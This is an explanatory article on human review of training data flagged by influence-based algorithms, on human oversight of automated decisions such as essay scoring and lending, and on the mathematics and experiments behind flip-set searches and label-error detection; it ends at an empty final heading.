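# Human review of flagged training data and human oversight of automated decisions

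## What reviewers of flagged training data are asked to judge

Banks, employers and examination boards use statistical models to make or prepare decisions about people. These models learn from examples, such as past loans or past essays. Each example, called a training instance, has a label, which is the answer someone recorded for it, such as "repaid" or "hate speech". Some labels are wrong, and a model trained on wrong labels tends to repeat the mistakes. Researchers have therefore built algorithms that flag training instances for a person to check. Many flagged instances are correct, and the flag doesn't show which ones, so a human reviewer has to decide. People also step in later, when they check an automated decision or hear a complaint about one.

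### The cyclist essay

In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) fitted a simple model to 11,678 graded student essays, counting the top 10% of scores as an "A". The model outputs the probability that a new essay is an "A", and the essay gets the "A" if that probability is above a threshold of 0.5. People choose the threshold. For the paper's hate-speech dataset, where hateful posts were scarce, the researchers set it at 0.25.

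One test essay began "The cyclist in this essay was a very brave man". The model put it below the threshold, although its reference label, which came from human scores, was "A". The researchers then looked for a flip set, a small set of training instances whose removal before training would reverse the prediction. They estimated each instance's effect instead of repeatedly retraining the model. The set they found contained one essay, labelled "not an A", whose writer discussed the mood of a memoir and argued that the person at its centre was happy. Retraining the model without that essay changes its prediction for the cyclist essay to "A".

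Nothing in the paper shows that anyone misgraded the memoir essay, which may simply have been middling. The authors suggest instead that the writer of the cyclist essay could reasonably call the memoir essay irrelevant, and the exam questions give that some support. According to *Prompt- and Trait Relation-aware Cross-prompt Essay Trait Scoring* (2023), which reproduces the tasks behind the essay collection, one task asked how features of the setting affect a cyclist and another asked students to describe the mood of a memoir. *Co-Attention Based Neural Network for Source-Dependent Essay Scoring* (2019) also gives different scoring scales, from 0 to 3 for the cyclist task and from 0 to 4 for the memoir task. However, the researchers trained one model on essays from different tasks so that it would learn what separates strong essays from the rest, and a weak essay about a memoir might help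 it do so.

Yang, Jain and Wallace describe a method that finds training points with a large effect on a prediction, but they warn that these points "may or may not be noisy or problematic instances". A person must assess whether the points are accurate and relevant. Whether an essay like this one would justify a new grade is a separate dispute.

### Accuracy, relevance and four verdicts

The paper names the two questions, accuracy and relevance, without defining them. Accuracy is most naturally understood as a question about the instance by itself, namely whether its recorded label is the one that the labelling rules would give if properly applied. A reviewer would reread the memoir essay against the scoring guide for the memoir task and ask whether it belonged below the top 10%. Relevance is whether the instance is reasonable evidence about how to decide a particular case. A reviewer who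 considers both questions can reach one of four verdicts.

- The label is wrong. A grader gave the memoir essay too low a score, say, or someone mistyped it.
- The label is right, but the instance is irrelevant to the case. This is what the writer of the cyclist essay would argue.
- The label is right and the instance is relevant, so there is nothing to correct.
- The reviewer cannot settle the matter.

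Correct and relevant training examples can still push a model towards a wrong answer. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) describe a model that misread a handwritten 4 as a 2. Of the ten training images that most influenced the error, six pushed the model towards it, and all six were 2s similar in shape to the misread digit. A model that reads handwriting has to learn from untidy 2s, so a reviewer would have no good reason to remove them.

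Relevance is often harder to judge than it was with the memoir. In another example from Yang, Jain and Wallace, a model misclassified a favourable film review as unfavourable because of a single training instance, a negative review that read "An overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". The favourable review also mentioned sex and drugs. Yang, Jain and Wallace call the similarity superficial, which seems fair. But both texts are one-line film reviews, and the model's only task was to classify film reviews. It is unclear how much latitude a reviewer has to call a correct instance irrelevant, and the paper offers no standard.

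It is not always clear whether a label is accurate. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) explains that two or three people graded each essay in the collection and that their scores were added to give the final score. A new reader who would give one point less has not shown that the old score was wrong. The cutoff at the top 10% makes errors harder to identify, because an essay just below it gets the same label as a very poor one. Reviewers also make mistakes. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) points out that statistical corrections usually treat a human checker's label as the truth, although in practice those labels are noisy and only some items reach an expert or adjudicator. Reviewers need written criteria to judge borderline labels, and these are sometimes missing. According to the audit *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026),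 many errors in that collection of 400,000 labelled documents came from category boundaries that nobody had specified.

Reviewers doing routine data cleaning are not asked to judge relevance, because there is no disputed decision for a sample to be relevant to. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework* (2026) describes a procedure for handwritten text in which reviewers look at every sample where a text recogniser's character error rate exceeds 0.25. They sort the samples by type of problem, fix or remove the faulty ones, and keep those that are valid but hard to read.

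### Three places where people step in

Before an organisation makes an automated decision, someone collects data, people or models label it, and developers train a model on it. The model makes a prediction about a new case, and the organisation turns that prediction into a decision. The person affected may then appeal.

The Texas school exams are a working example of the sequence. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state's education agency gathered 3,000 student answers and put them through two rounds of human scoring, and that its automated scoring engine learned from these to score as a human would. In a live exam, the engine scores the written answers first, and at least 25% of them then go to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency. These include answers that are blank, very short or apparently off-topic, and those on which the engine has "low confidence", according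 to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*. Schools that distrust a score can ask for a new one.

People can review such a system at three points.

| Review point | Who does it | What they usually see | What a correction changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking training instances | Annotators, dataset maintainers, subject experts | The instance and its label, sometimes the reason for the flag | Later versions of the model |
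| Checking single decisions | Exam scorers, radiologists, recruiters | The case and the model's output, sometimes a confidence score | The decision at hand |
| Hearing a challenge | Rescorers, appeal officers | The case, the decision and the objection to it | A decision already made |

The phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish between these jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that computer scientists use it both for an annotator who labels examples for a learning system and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose to sort the roles by how each causally affects decisions. A person who acts as a gate must contribute before any decision can be made. A person who acts as a switch can stop or change a decision that would otherwise go ahead without them. Periodic reviewers who adjust or retrain a system after the fact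 affect only its future behaviour. The same is true of most checking of training data. Correcting the memoir essay's label would not change the cyclist essay's grade unless someone also retrained the model and graded the cyclist essay again.

**Checking training instances** can be quick when the question is simple. For *OpenVeil* (2026), a tool that finds and obscures people in video, one of the authors checked frames that language models had already labelled, confirming or correcting the boxes drawn around people. Across all its review queues, the tool logged decisions on 3,194 frames in about 2.4 hours of active work, with a median of 0.6 seconds a frame. Essays take longer because reviewers have to read them. The flip sets that Yang, Jain and Wallace found for essays, using the same kind of model as in the cyclist case, averaged 135 instances, so the single memoir essay was unusually little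 to review.

Most people take human oversight to mean **checking single decisions**. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans. Radiologists or emergency clinicians review its output and decide on treatment, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the software's performance over time. The framework separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which can lead to retraining, and from compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. A radiologist correcting one report works from the scan and knowledge of the patient, without using the scans that trained the software.

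In one mode of the hiring audit in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), a person reviews flagged rejections before they become final, which makes that person a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. The audit flags decisions rather than training instances, so the reviewer judges whether the applicant should have advanced.

A wrong decision does not always mean that a training label was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes a lender that refuses everyone whose estimated chance of repayment falls below a threshold. Some of those people would have repaid. The lender accepts that risk when it sets the threshold, and perfect training labels would not remove it.

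**Hearing a challenge** begins when the affected person raises one, which is usually hard to do. Huang and Grote (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the person who received the decision, normally a layperson, must detect any error. They distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from the stronger evidence needed to overturn the decision, and they ask only for the weaker kind at the outset. Even that can be hard to get because, as Freiesleben and colleagues note, a loan applicant typically knows only the information she entered herself, not what the bank took from its own databases or public records. Training data is even harder for the affected person to examine. The student who wrote about the cyclist could not have found the memoir essay without help from someone who had both the model and its training set.

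Texas schools filed 64,489 requests to rescore reading answers in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which draws on Texas Tribune reporting and state data. Human rescorers raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. Because schools chose which answers to submit, that rate does not show how often the scoring engine errs. People had originally assigned 42% of the scores that were raised.

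### Two reasons for a flag

An algorithm may flag a training instance for its influence on a decision, which is how much the model's output would change if someone removed or relabelled the instance. The memoir essay was flagged for this reason, and its label may have looked ordinary.

The algorithm may also flag an instance because its label looks improbable. Confident learning, a widely used method, compares each label with the probabilities predicted by a model that was not trained on that instance. If the model gave an essay a 97% chance of an "A" and the recorded label was "not an A", the essay would be a likely candidate for review, even if no decision about anyone had depended on it.

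What a reviewer needs to judge depends on why the instance was flagged. If its label is improbable, the reviewer judges whether the label is accurate. If the instance influenced a decision, the reviewer also judges whether it is relevant, but its influence is no particular reason to suspect the label. Influence functions can be used for both kinds of flag. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) ranks instances by self-influence, the effect of an instance on the model's fit to that same instance. A high value suggests that the rest of the data does not support the label. Many of the highest-ranked digits in the paper were ambiguous, badly distorted or close in shape to another digit, so a reviewer would still have had to look at each one.

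Improbability is also a poor guide to labeling mistakes when the mistakes are common and consistent. The model then learns them as if they were correct, so the wrong labels look probable. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* reports this failure for confident learning and concludes that only human review could establish the error rate.

### Base rate, precision and recall

Three quantities describe how well flags match errors. The base rate is the share of labels in the dataset that are wrong. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that are flagged.

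Jørgensen and colleagues took 11,791 images of handwritten 4s and 9s and deliberately relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s. This made about 1,190 labels wrong, a base rate of 10%. At one setting, their method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels (its recall) and 0.40% of the correct ones. That comes to about 1,070 wrong labels and 42 correct ones, so precision is about 96%, and only about 4% of the flagged images a reviewer saw would be false alarms.

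If only 1% of the labels were wrong and the method flagged the same proportions of wrong and correct labels as before, it would catch about 106 errors and flag about 47 correct labels, so its precision would fall to 69%. At a base rate of 0.1%, fewer than one flag in five would mark a real error. Precision falls because there are fewer errors to find among about the same number of correct labels, not because the method is worse.

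An algorithm picks flagged items because they look suspicious, so a reviewer has to check a random sample to estimate the base rate of errors. The reviewer for *OpenVeil* checked one and found that 17 of 271 boxes (6%) were wrong, mostly because the models had mistaken boots beside an animal pen for a person.

The share of flagged labels that are wrong also varies between methods. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that, in image datasets with known labelling errors, 93.7% of the instances flagged by its own audit had wrong labels, compared with 84.6% for confident learning and 75.3% for a simpler method that flags the instances a model fits worst. A reviewer checking the simpler method's flags would have found that about one label in four was correct.

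## Mathematical analysis: finding the training points behind a decision

A researcher could measure exactly how much one training essay mattered to the cyclist essay's grade by deleting it, retraining the model and comparing the two predictions. Doing this for every training essay would take 11,678 training runs and would still miss essays that matter only in combination. There are about 68 million pairs of training essays, and far more sets of ten. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) calculate in *Finding Most Influential Sets* that testing every set of ten from only 100 observations would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second per set. The search for flip sets therefore relies on estimates.

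### The influence of one instance on one prediction

The usual estimate comes from influence functions, a statistical technique that Koh and Liang brought into machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that turn an input into a prediction. A loss measures how far the prediction for a training instance is from its label. Training finds the parameters that minimize the average loss over all n training instances. The estimate then takes three steps.

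1. The gradient of the loss on instance i, written gᵢ, gives the direction in which a small change in the parameters would raise that loss fastest, and how fast. At the lowest point of the average loss, the gradients of all the instances add up to zero. Without instance i they generally don't, so the parameters have to move.
2. How far they move depends on how sharply the average loss curves around its lowest point. A table of second derivatives called the Hessian, H, records this curvature. Multiplying gᵢ by the inverse of the Hessian, H⁻¹, and dividing by n gives the estimated change in the parameters. If the other instances hold the model firmly in place, the curvature is strong and the change is small.
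3. The gradient of the prediction, ∇f(x), gives the response of the predicted probability for the disputed case x to each parameter. Multiplying each response by the estimated change in that parameter, and adding up the results, gives the change in the predicted probability.

In symbols, where the raised T stands for the multiplying and adding in the last step:

change in f(x) after removing instance i ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

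The result is approximate because the formula uses calculus to find the effect of counting an instance very slightly less, then extrapolates from that to leaving it out entirely. Koh and Liang tested the approximation on handwritten digit recognition using logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects on one misread digit and retrained the model 500 times, leaving out a different one each time. The estimates closely matched the actual changes.

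Koh and Liang estimated the effect of training points on the loss for the test case. Yang, Jain and Wallace instead estimated their effect on the predicted probability, because the decision threshold applies to that probability.

### An example with five loans

Suppose a lender has records of five past loans to borrowers with savings levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first two borrowers defaulted (label 0), the other three repaid (label 1), and all five labels are correct. The lender fits a least-squares line, the straight line with the smallest total squared error, and gets score = 0.3 × savings − 0.3. It approves anyone who scores above 0.5, so it refuses an applicant with savings of 2.5, who scores 0.45.

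The applicant's score is also a weighted sum of the five labels. The weights depend on the savings levels, not on who repaid. Adding the weights of the three borrowers who repaid gives 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.45.

| Savings level | Label | Weight of the label | Applicant's score if relabelled | Estimated score if removed | Actual score if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
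| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Relabelling a borrower moves the applicant's score by the full weight of that label. The influence formula estimates the effect of removing a borrower as the weight times the gap between the line's score for that borrower and the label. Borrower 2 has a weight of 0.25, a score of 0.30 on the line and a label of 0, so the estimated change is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. Borrower 1 lies exactly on the line, so removing it changes nothing.

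Any one of three changes would therefore get the applicant the loan: relabelling borrower 1, relabelling borrower 2, or removing borrower 2. None of them would correct a mistake. A reviewer who looked up borrower 2 would find that the borrower had indeed defaulted.

### Searching for a flip set

The simple search of Yang, Jain and Wallace estimates how much removing each training instance would change the disputed prediction. It sorts the instances, starting with those whose removal would move the prediction furthest toward the other outcome, and adds up the estimated changes as it goes down the list. When the total is large enough to move the prediction across the threshold, it returns the instances counted so far. If the list runs out first, it returns nothing. Computer scientists call such a search greedy because it always takes the largest remaining item and never revisits earlier choices.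 With the five loans, it would take borrower 2, reach an estimated score of 0.525 and stop.

Yang, Jain and Wallace learned during peer review that economists had already published a similar algorithm for checking whether a research finding depends on a few observations. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from that work. In a trial of small loans covering more than 16,500 households, dropping 15 households produced a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

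The iterative version begins with the set that the simple search returned. It updates the parameters as if those instances had been removed, re-estimates their influence at the new parameters, and searches among them for a smaller set. It stops when the set no longer shrinks, which took 2.3 passes on average. On the essays, this cut the average set from 352 instances to 134 when the model represented each text by the words in it. Each pass searches only the previous set, so the iterative version cannot add instances that the simple search missed.

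Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, ask which labels someone would have to change instead. The search is the same as the simple one, but the estimate uses the difference between the instance's gradient under its present label and its gradient under the opposite label:

change in f(x) after relabelling instance i ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gᵢ with the old label − gᵢ with the new label)

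Relabelling usually needs fewer instances than removal because it changes the gradient more. In logistic regression, an instance's gradient is its features multiplied by the gap between the predicted probability and the label. If the model gives the recorded label a 95% probability, that gap is only 0.05, so removing the instance has little effect. Relabelling it changes the gap by 1, which is 20 times as much. On data with no added errors, relabelling sets for loan decisions averaged 67 instances, compared with 440 for the iterative removal search. For hate speech, the averages were 49 and 412.

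### How often the searches work

The set of training points an algorithm returns is a prediction about what retraining would do, and both papers tested these predictions by retraining. The table gives their results for models that represent texts by the words in them. The removal columns show results for the iterative search, and every percentage is out of all the test texts.

| Dataset | Removal: set found | Removal: prediction flipped | Average removal set | Relabelling: set found | Relabelling: prediction flipped |
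|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78% | 78% | 151 | 100% | 72% |
| Essays | 12% | 11% | 134 | 77% | 40% |
| Hate speech | 67% | 60% | 415 | 99% | 87% |
| Tweets | 99% | 91% | 177 | 100% | 75% |

When the search found a set of training points to remove, removing them usually flipped the decision. This was less true when the researchers represented the texts with BERT, a neural language model. With BERT, the search found sets for 90% of tweets, but removal flipped the decision for only 68%. For the essays, it found sets for 9%, and removal flipped the decision for 8%.

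Relabelling sets were easier to find but failed more often. About half of the sets found for essays did not flip the prediction. According to the abstract of the relabelling paper, relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points "can always flip a prediction", but only 39% to 87% of predictions flipped across the paper's own retraining tests.

A model trained only on "A" essays would give nearly everything an "A", so a removal set must exist for almost any essay that did not get one. The low rate for essays is therefore not evidence that their grades are hard to flip. The search fails because the sum of its estimates never reaches the threshold.

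The same thing happens with the five loans if the lender raises the threshold to 0.6. Only borrowers 2 and 5 have positive estimates, 0.075 and 0.02, so removing both is estimated to raise the score to 0.545. The search would return nothing, although removing those two borrowers and refitting the line gives 0.607. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) suggests it also contributed that Yang, Jain and Wallace lowered the threshold for the hate-speech data but not for the essays, where "A"s were about as scarce as hateful posts.

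Yang, Jain and Wallace also suggest that a small flip set may be a sign of a fragile prediction, although they did not test this. Small sets tended to go with predictions near the threshold, but the researchers also found them for predictions the model made with high confidence, so set size provides information beyond the model's confidence.

Both papers studied only models with a convex loss, meaning that the average loss is shaped like a single bowl with one lowest point. Even for these models, a search returns one flip set when there may be several. The refused applicant could cite borrower 1 or borrower 2, and a lender could defend one record without addressing the other. Yang, Jain and Wallace acknowledge that this complicates a challenge to the decision. They add that if training involves chance, such as a random order for processing the instances, which instances are in the set may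 depend on the random seed, the arbitrary number that determines the random choices.

### Why adding up influences can mislead

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that greedy searches based on influence can fail even when the model is a straight line. One cause is leverage, the weight that a point's own label has in the line's score for that point. The influence formula ignores leverage. Dividing the estimate by 1 minus the leverage gives the true effect of removing one point. Borrower 5 has a leverage of 0.6, so the estimated change of 0.02 becomes 0.02 / 0.4 = 0.05. Borrower 2 has a leverage of 0.3, so its estimate rises from 0.075 to about 0.107. Because the correction differs from point to point, the uncorrected estimates can rank the wrong point first.

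Correcting for leverage is easy in linear regression, but even with the correction, the effects of removing two points separately may not add up to the effect of removing both.

Hu and colleagues call one form of this **amplification**. Removing borrower 1 has no effect and removing borrower 2 adds 0.107 to the applicant's score, but removing both adds 0.55. The remaining borrowers all repaid, so the line becomes flat and everyone scores 1. Clusters of similar records are especially prone to amplification. For example, if a dataset contains two identical records, each with leverage 0.4, removing both has six times the effect of removing one.

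The opposite effect is **cancellation**. Removing borrower 5 raises the applicant's score to 0.50, and removing borrower 1 doesn't change it, but removing both lowers it to 0.42. A search that selected these two because neither removal lowered the score on its own would have moved the applicant further from approval.

Interactions between training points also matter when researchers use influence scores to select training data. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports an experiment that used these scores to choose sets of 500 to 5,000 images for training a small neural network. The network did worse than one trained on randomly chosen images because the selection left out whole classes. Accounting for interactions between images helped, but random selection still did better at most set sizes.

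An adaptive greedy search removes the most influential point, refits the model and recalculates every influence before choosing the next point. To select two of the five borrowers, it removes borrower 2 first. Borrower 1 then becomes highly influential, and removing both brings the score to 1. A search that ranks the borrowers only once would pick borrowers 2 and 5 and reach 0.61. In tests by Hu and colleagues on two tabular datasets and a small neural network for handwritten digits, the adaptive search found more influential sets than the one-off ranking at every set size. It takes more computation because it refits the model repeatedly.

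The adaptive search cannot undo its first choice. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example of five points on a graph, where the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three. A search that starts with that point can never find that set.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the search. Huang and colleagues asked only whether an algorithm can find any small set of points whose removal reverses the direction of a fitted line. In one test, they generated 1,000 points with a falling trend and added ten points far to one side, which made the overall line rise. Methods that rank the points a single time chose a mixture of ordinary points and outliers, and removing those points did not reverse the line. The adaptive search chose exactly the ten outliers. It was the only method that passed every test in the paper, on both artificial and real data, although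 the researchers could make it fail with specially constructed data.

An applicant who wants to dispute a decision needs a flip set, a set of training points whose removal changes the decision, but not necessarily the smallest one, so these results are encouraging for linear regression. They do not carry over directly to the searches of Yang, Jain and Wallace, whose iterative version refines a set obtained by ranking once. Even when retraining confirms that removing a set changes the decision, the set's size is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest flip set.

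For some linear models, Konrad and Kuschnig can find the most influential set of a given size exactly. When the quantity of interest is a single slope, the effect of removing a set equals one sum divided by another, and both sums are easy to update. The algorithm starts from a guess at the largest possible effect, uses it to score every point, and takes the highest-scoring points as its set. It then calculates the effect of removing that set and uses the result as the next guess. When the set stops changing, no other set of that size has a larger effect. If the model includes other variables, the algorithm adjusts for them at the start but not again after removing points, so the guarantee covers only the adjusted data.

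### Linear models with uncertain labels

An organisation may suspect that some of its labels are wrong without knowing which. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) ask which predictions could change if those labels were corrected. They call the problem dataset multiplicity because many slightly different datasets are compatible with what the organisation knows. Someone has to specify how many labels may be wrong, how far off each could be, and which people's labels are in doubt.

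For linear regression Meyer and colleagues can then calculate the exact range of possible predictions. As in the loan example, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The list of weights is

z = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ

where x holds the details of the disputed case and X is the table of details for all the training instances. The labels do not appear in this formula, so changing them leaves the weights alone. The algorithm multiplies each weight by the largest permitted change in that label, which shows how far the label could push the prediction up. If at most k labels may be wrong, it adds the k largest upward pushes to the prediction to get the highest possible value. It finds the lowest value in the same way. If both values fall on the same side of the threshold, no permitted combination of errors could change the decision. Removing instances doesn't allow the same shortcut, because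 it changes X and with it all the weights.

If any one of the five loan labels might be wrong, the applicant's score could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and the refusal is in doubt. If the lender doubts only the repayment labels, the range is 0.25 to 0.45, and the refusal stands. Which errors are plausible cannot be calculated. Meyer and colleagues say that this requires judgement and recommend involving experts on the subject.

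The method was applied to US mortgage applications and to predicting whether people in Wisconsin earned more than $50,000. The table shows the share of test predictions that could change.

| Labels that may be wrong | Mortgage decisions | Income predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.1% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 38.7% | 49.3% |
| 2% | 66.3% | 76.7% |
| 5% | 99.6% | 98.3% |

These worst-case figures assume that the wrong labels are the 1% that would do most to change the prediction in question, and that 1% differs from one applicant to the next. Errors scattered at random would flip far fewer predictions. The figures therefore measure how many predictions an organisation cannot vouch for based on a low error rate alone, which matters for whether it treats applicants fairly. Meyer and colleagues suggest passing such cases to a person or a second model in high-stakes settings.

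### Wrapper boxes for neural networks

Neural networks do not have a convex loss, so the mathematics justifying the searches above no longer applies. Su and colleagues get around this by using a simpler model, the "wrapper box", to make the final prediction. They train a neural network as usual, take the list of numbers that represents each text just before the network's last step, and give that list to the wrapper box.

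The most successful wrapper for finding flip sets was nearest neighbours, which finds the training texts whose representations are most similar to that of a new text and predicts its label by a vote over theirs. To find a flip set, the algorithm takes the training texts that share the predicted label, ranks them by closeness to the disputed text, and removes them in batches until the prediction changes. It then tries to shrink the set. Because it checks the outcome directly instead of estimating it, every set it returns flips the prediction.

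Su and colleagues compared this method with the searches of Yang, Jain and Wallace on two tasks. On one of them, detecting toxic statements, the simple removal search found a working set for 27% of test statements, with a median size of 51. Nearest neighbours found one for every test statement, with a median size of 211 out of about 6,900 training statements. The medians are not directly comparable, because the first covers only the statements for which the removal search succeeded.

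The second task was judging how two sentences relate logically. The older searches proposed sets for 90% of cases, but fewer than 1% of cases flipped. The comparison is somewhat unfair because these searches were built for decisions with two possible outcomes, and this task has three. The nearest-neighbour method again succeeded every time, with a median set of about 78 training points.

The wrappers had little effect on accuracy. On the toxicity task, 6 of 48 comparisons between a wrapper and the original network showed a statistically significant difference, and in three of those the wrapper did better.

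However, a flip set found in this way explains the wrapper's decision, not the network's, so it is useful only if the organisation lets the wrapper decide. It also misses part of the training data's effect, because the network learned its representations from all the training texts, and removing some of them from the vote doesn't undo that learning. A reviewer would still have to read about 200 statements for a typical toxicity decision.

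### Influence estimates in large models

If the network itself makes the decision, developers can only estimate which training points influenced it. The formula at the start of this section assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. A neural network's loss has many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* describes the usual fix, which is to replace the Hessian with an approximation that has no downward curvature and add a small constant to it.

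The repair makes the calculation possible but changes its meaning. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), the result for a neural network describes how the trained model would respond to giving a sentence more weight, "rather than a direct prediction of retraining without it". The estimate therefore no longer supports the claim that makes a flip set interesting, that the decision would have been different without these instances.

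Tests on language models have been discouraging. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*). They point to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian for such large models and to uncertainty about whether training had converged. Their most basic objection is that a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the actual effects of removing or reweighting training examples.

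Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether high-scoring examples are at least the right kind of example. They trained pairs of language models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection without the sentences that had a chosen property. The property might be a grammatical construction, such as "The boy hurt himself", or a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. If only the first model learned the property, it presumably learned it from the removed sentences, so those should score highly. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always have the property, and the results varied with the property, model size and approximation method.

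The models in that experiment were small by current standards. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Ruis and colleagues (2025) of larger models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. In that study, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring documents in only 30% to 55% of cases.

In a large model, a high influence score gives a reviewer a reasonable lead but is weak evidence that the training example changed the decision. Only retraining without the example can show that, and one run is not enough, because a different random seed can also change a prediction. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from the training data of GPT2-small, a language model whose design dates from 2019. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on the full data and 50 models that each left out one example.

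## Computer experiments: planted errors and the removal of correct points

Influence scores also have a more modest use, helping a reviewer find wrong labels. To test a ranking for that purpose, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, and for most datasets nobody does. They usually plant errors by changing some of the labels, then train a model on the altered data and count how many of the changed labels an algorithm puts near the top of its list.

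### The standard test

Koh and Liang ran the version that later papers have copied. They took 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam, flipped a random 10% of the labels, and trained a logistic regression model on the words in the emails. They then ranked the emails by self-influence, using the influence formula with each instance's own loss in place of the prediction for a disputed case:

self-influence of instance i ≈ (1/n) · gᵢᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

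A program simulated the reviewer by going down the list and restoring every flipped label it reached. Over 40 repetitions, each with different flips, following the list repaired the dataset in fewer checks than choosing emails at random or starting with those the model fitted worst.

The five loans from the previous section show why the ranking works and how it can fail. For a least-squares line, self-influence is proportional to the leverage times the squared gap between the label and the line. The table gives this product first with the correct labels, then with one planted error.

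| Savings level | All labels correct | Borrower 5 relabelled "defaulted" | Borrower 1 relabelled "repaid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.096 (planted) |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.147 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.216 (planted) | 0 |

When the error is in borrower 5's record, the ranking puts that record first by a wide margin. When the error is in borrower 1's record, the ranking puts borrower 2 first, because borrower 2's default, though real, is now the only one recorded in the data and so fits the line badly. The ranking always puts some record first, even when the data contain no errors.

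Researchers still use much the same test. *f-INE* (2025) follows Koh and Liang's set-up with handwritten digits and 20% random errors. *Integrated Influence* (2025) flips 10% of the labels in samples of 1,000 images. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), Li, Le and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, depending on the neural network and the method of estimating influence, so a ranking that works well with one network may be of little use with another.

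Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain that one reason researchers often count recovered errors is that influence estimates for neural networks match the results of retraining so poorly. They found that the estimates are much closer to how the model would change if it stopped fitting one instance but kept its predictions close to its current ones. They argue that the estimates are still useful for finding mislabelled examples. An algorithm can therefore be good at finding planted errors and still be wrong about which decisions would change after retraining.

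### Planted errors and natural ones

Random flips mostly land on ordinary examples. If a clear photograph of a dog is labelled "ship", a model can infer the right label from the thousands of correctly labelled dogs in the dataset. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, observes that in most benchmark datasets the naturally mislabelled examples are relatively atypical. The rest of the data is less helpful for inferring the right labels of such examples.

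Random errors also have no common pattern. *Integrated Influence* gives this as part of the reason self-influence finds them: each planted error relates its image to its label in its own way, so no other instance supports it. Mistakes that follow a consistent pattern do support each other.

Some researchers plant errors that are harder to find. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, trained a model on the correct data and then gave 10% of the images the wrong label to which this model gave the highest probability. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) compares detectors on random errors and on labels from imperfect automatic rules, which produce the same errors repeatedly.

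The experimenters also know how many errors there are. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025), each algorithm flags exactly as many instances as there are wrong labels. This is fair to the algorithms and makes precision and recall equal, but a reviewer of real data doesn't know the number of errors and must decide when to stop. Without planted errors, there is also no record of which labels are wrong. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* counts 16 of the 20 highest-ranked digits in an unaltered collection as "wrongly labeled or ambiguous", which puts mistakes and hard cases in the same group.

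### The reviewer who never errs

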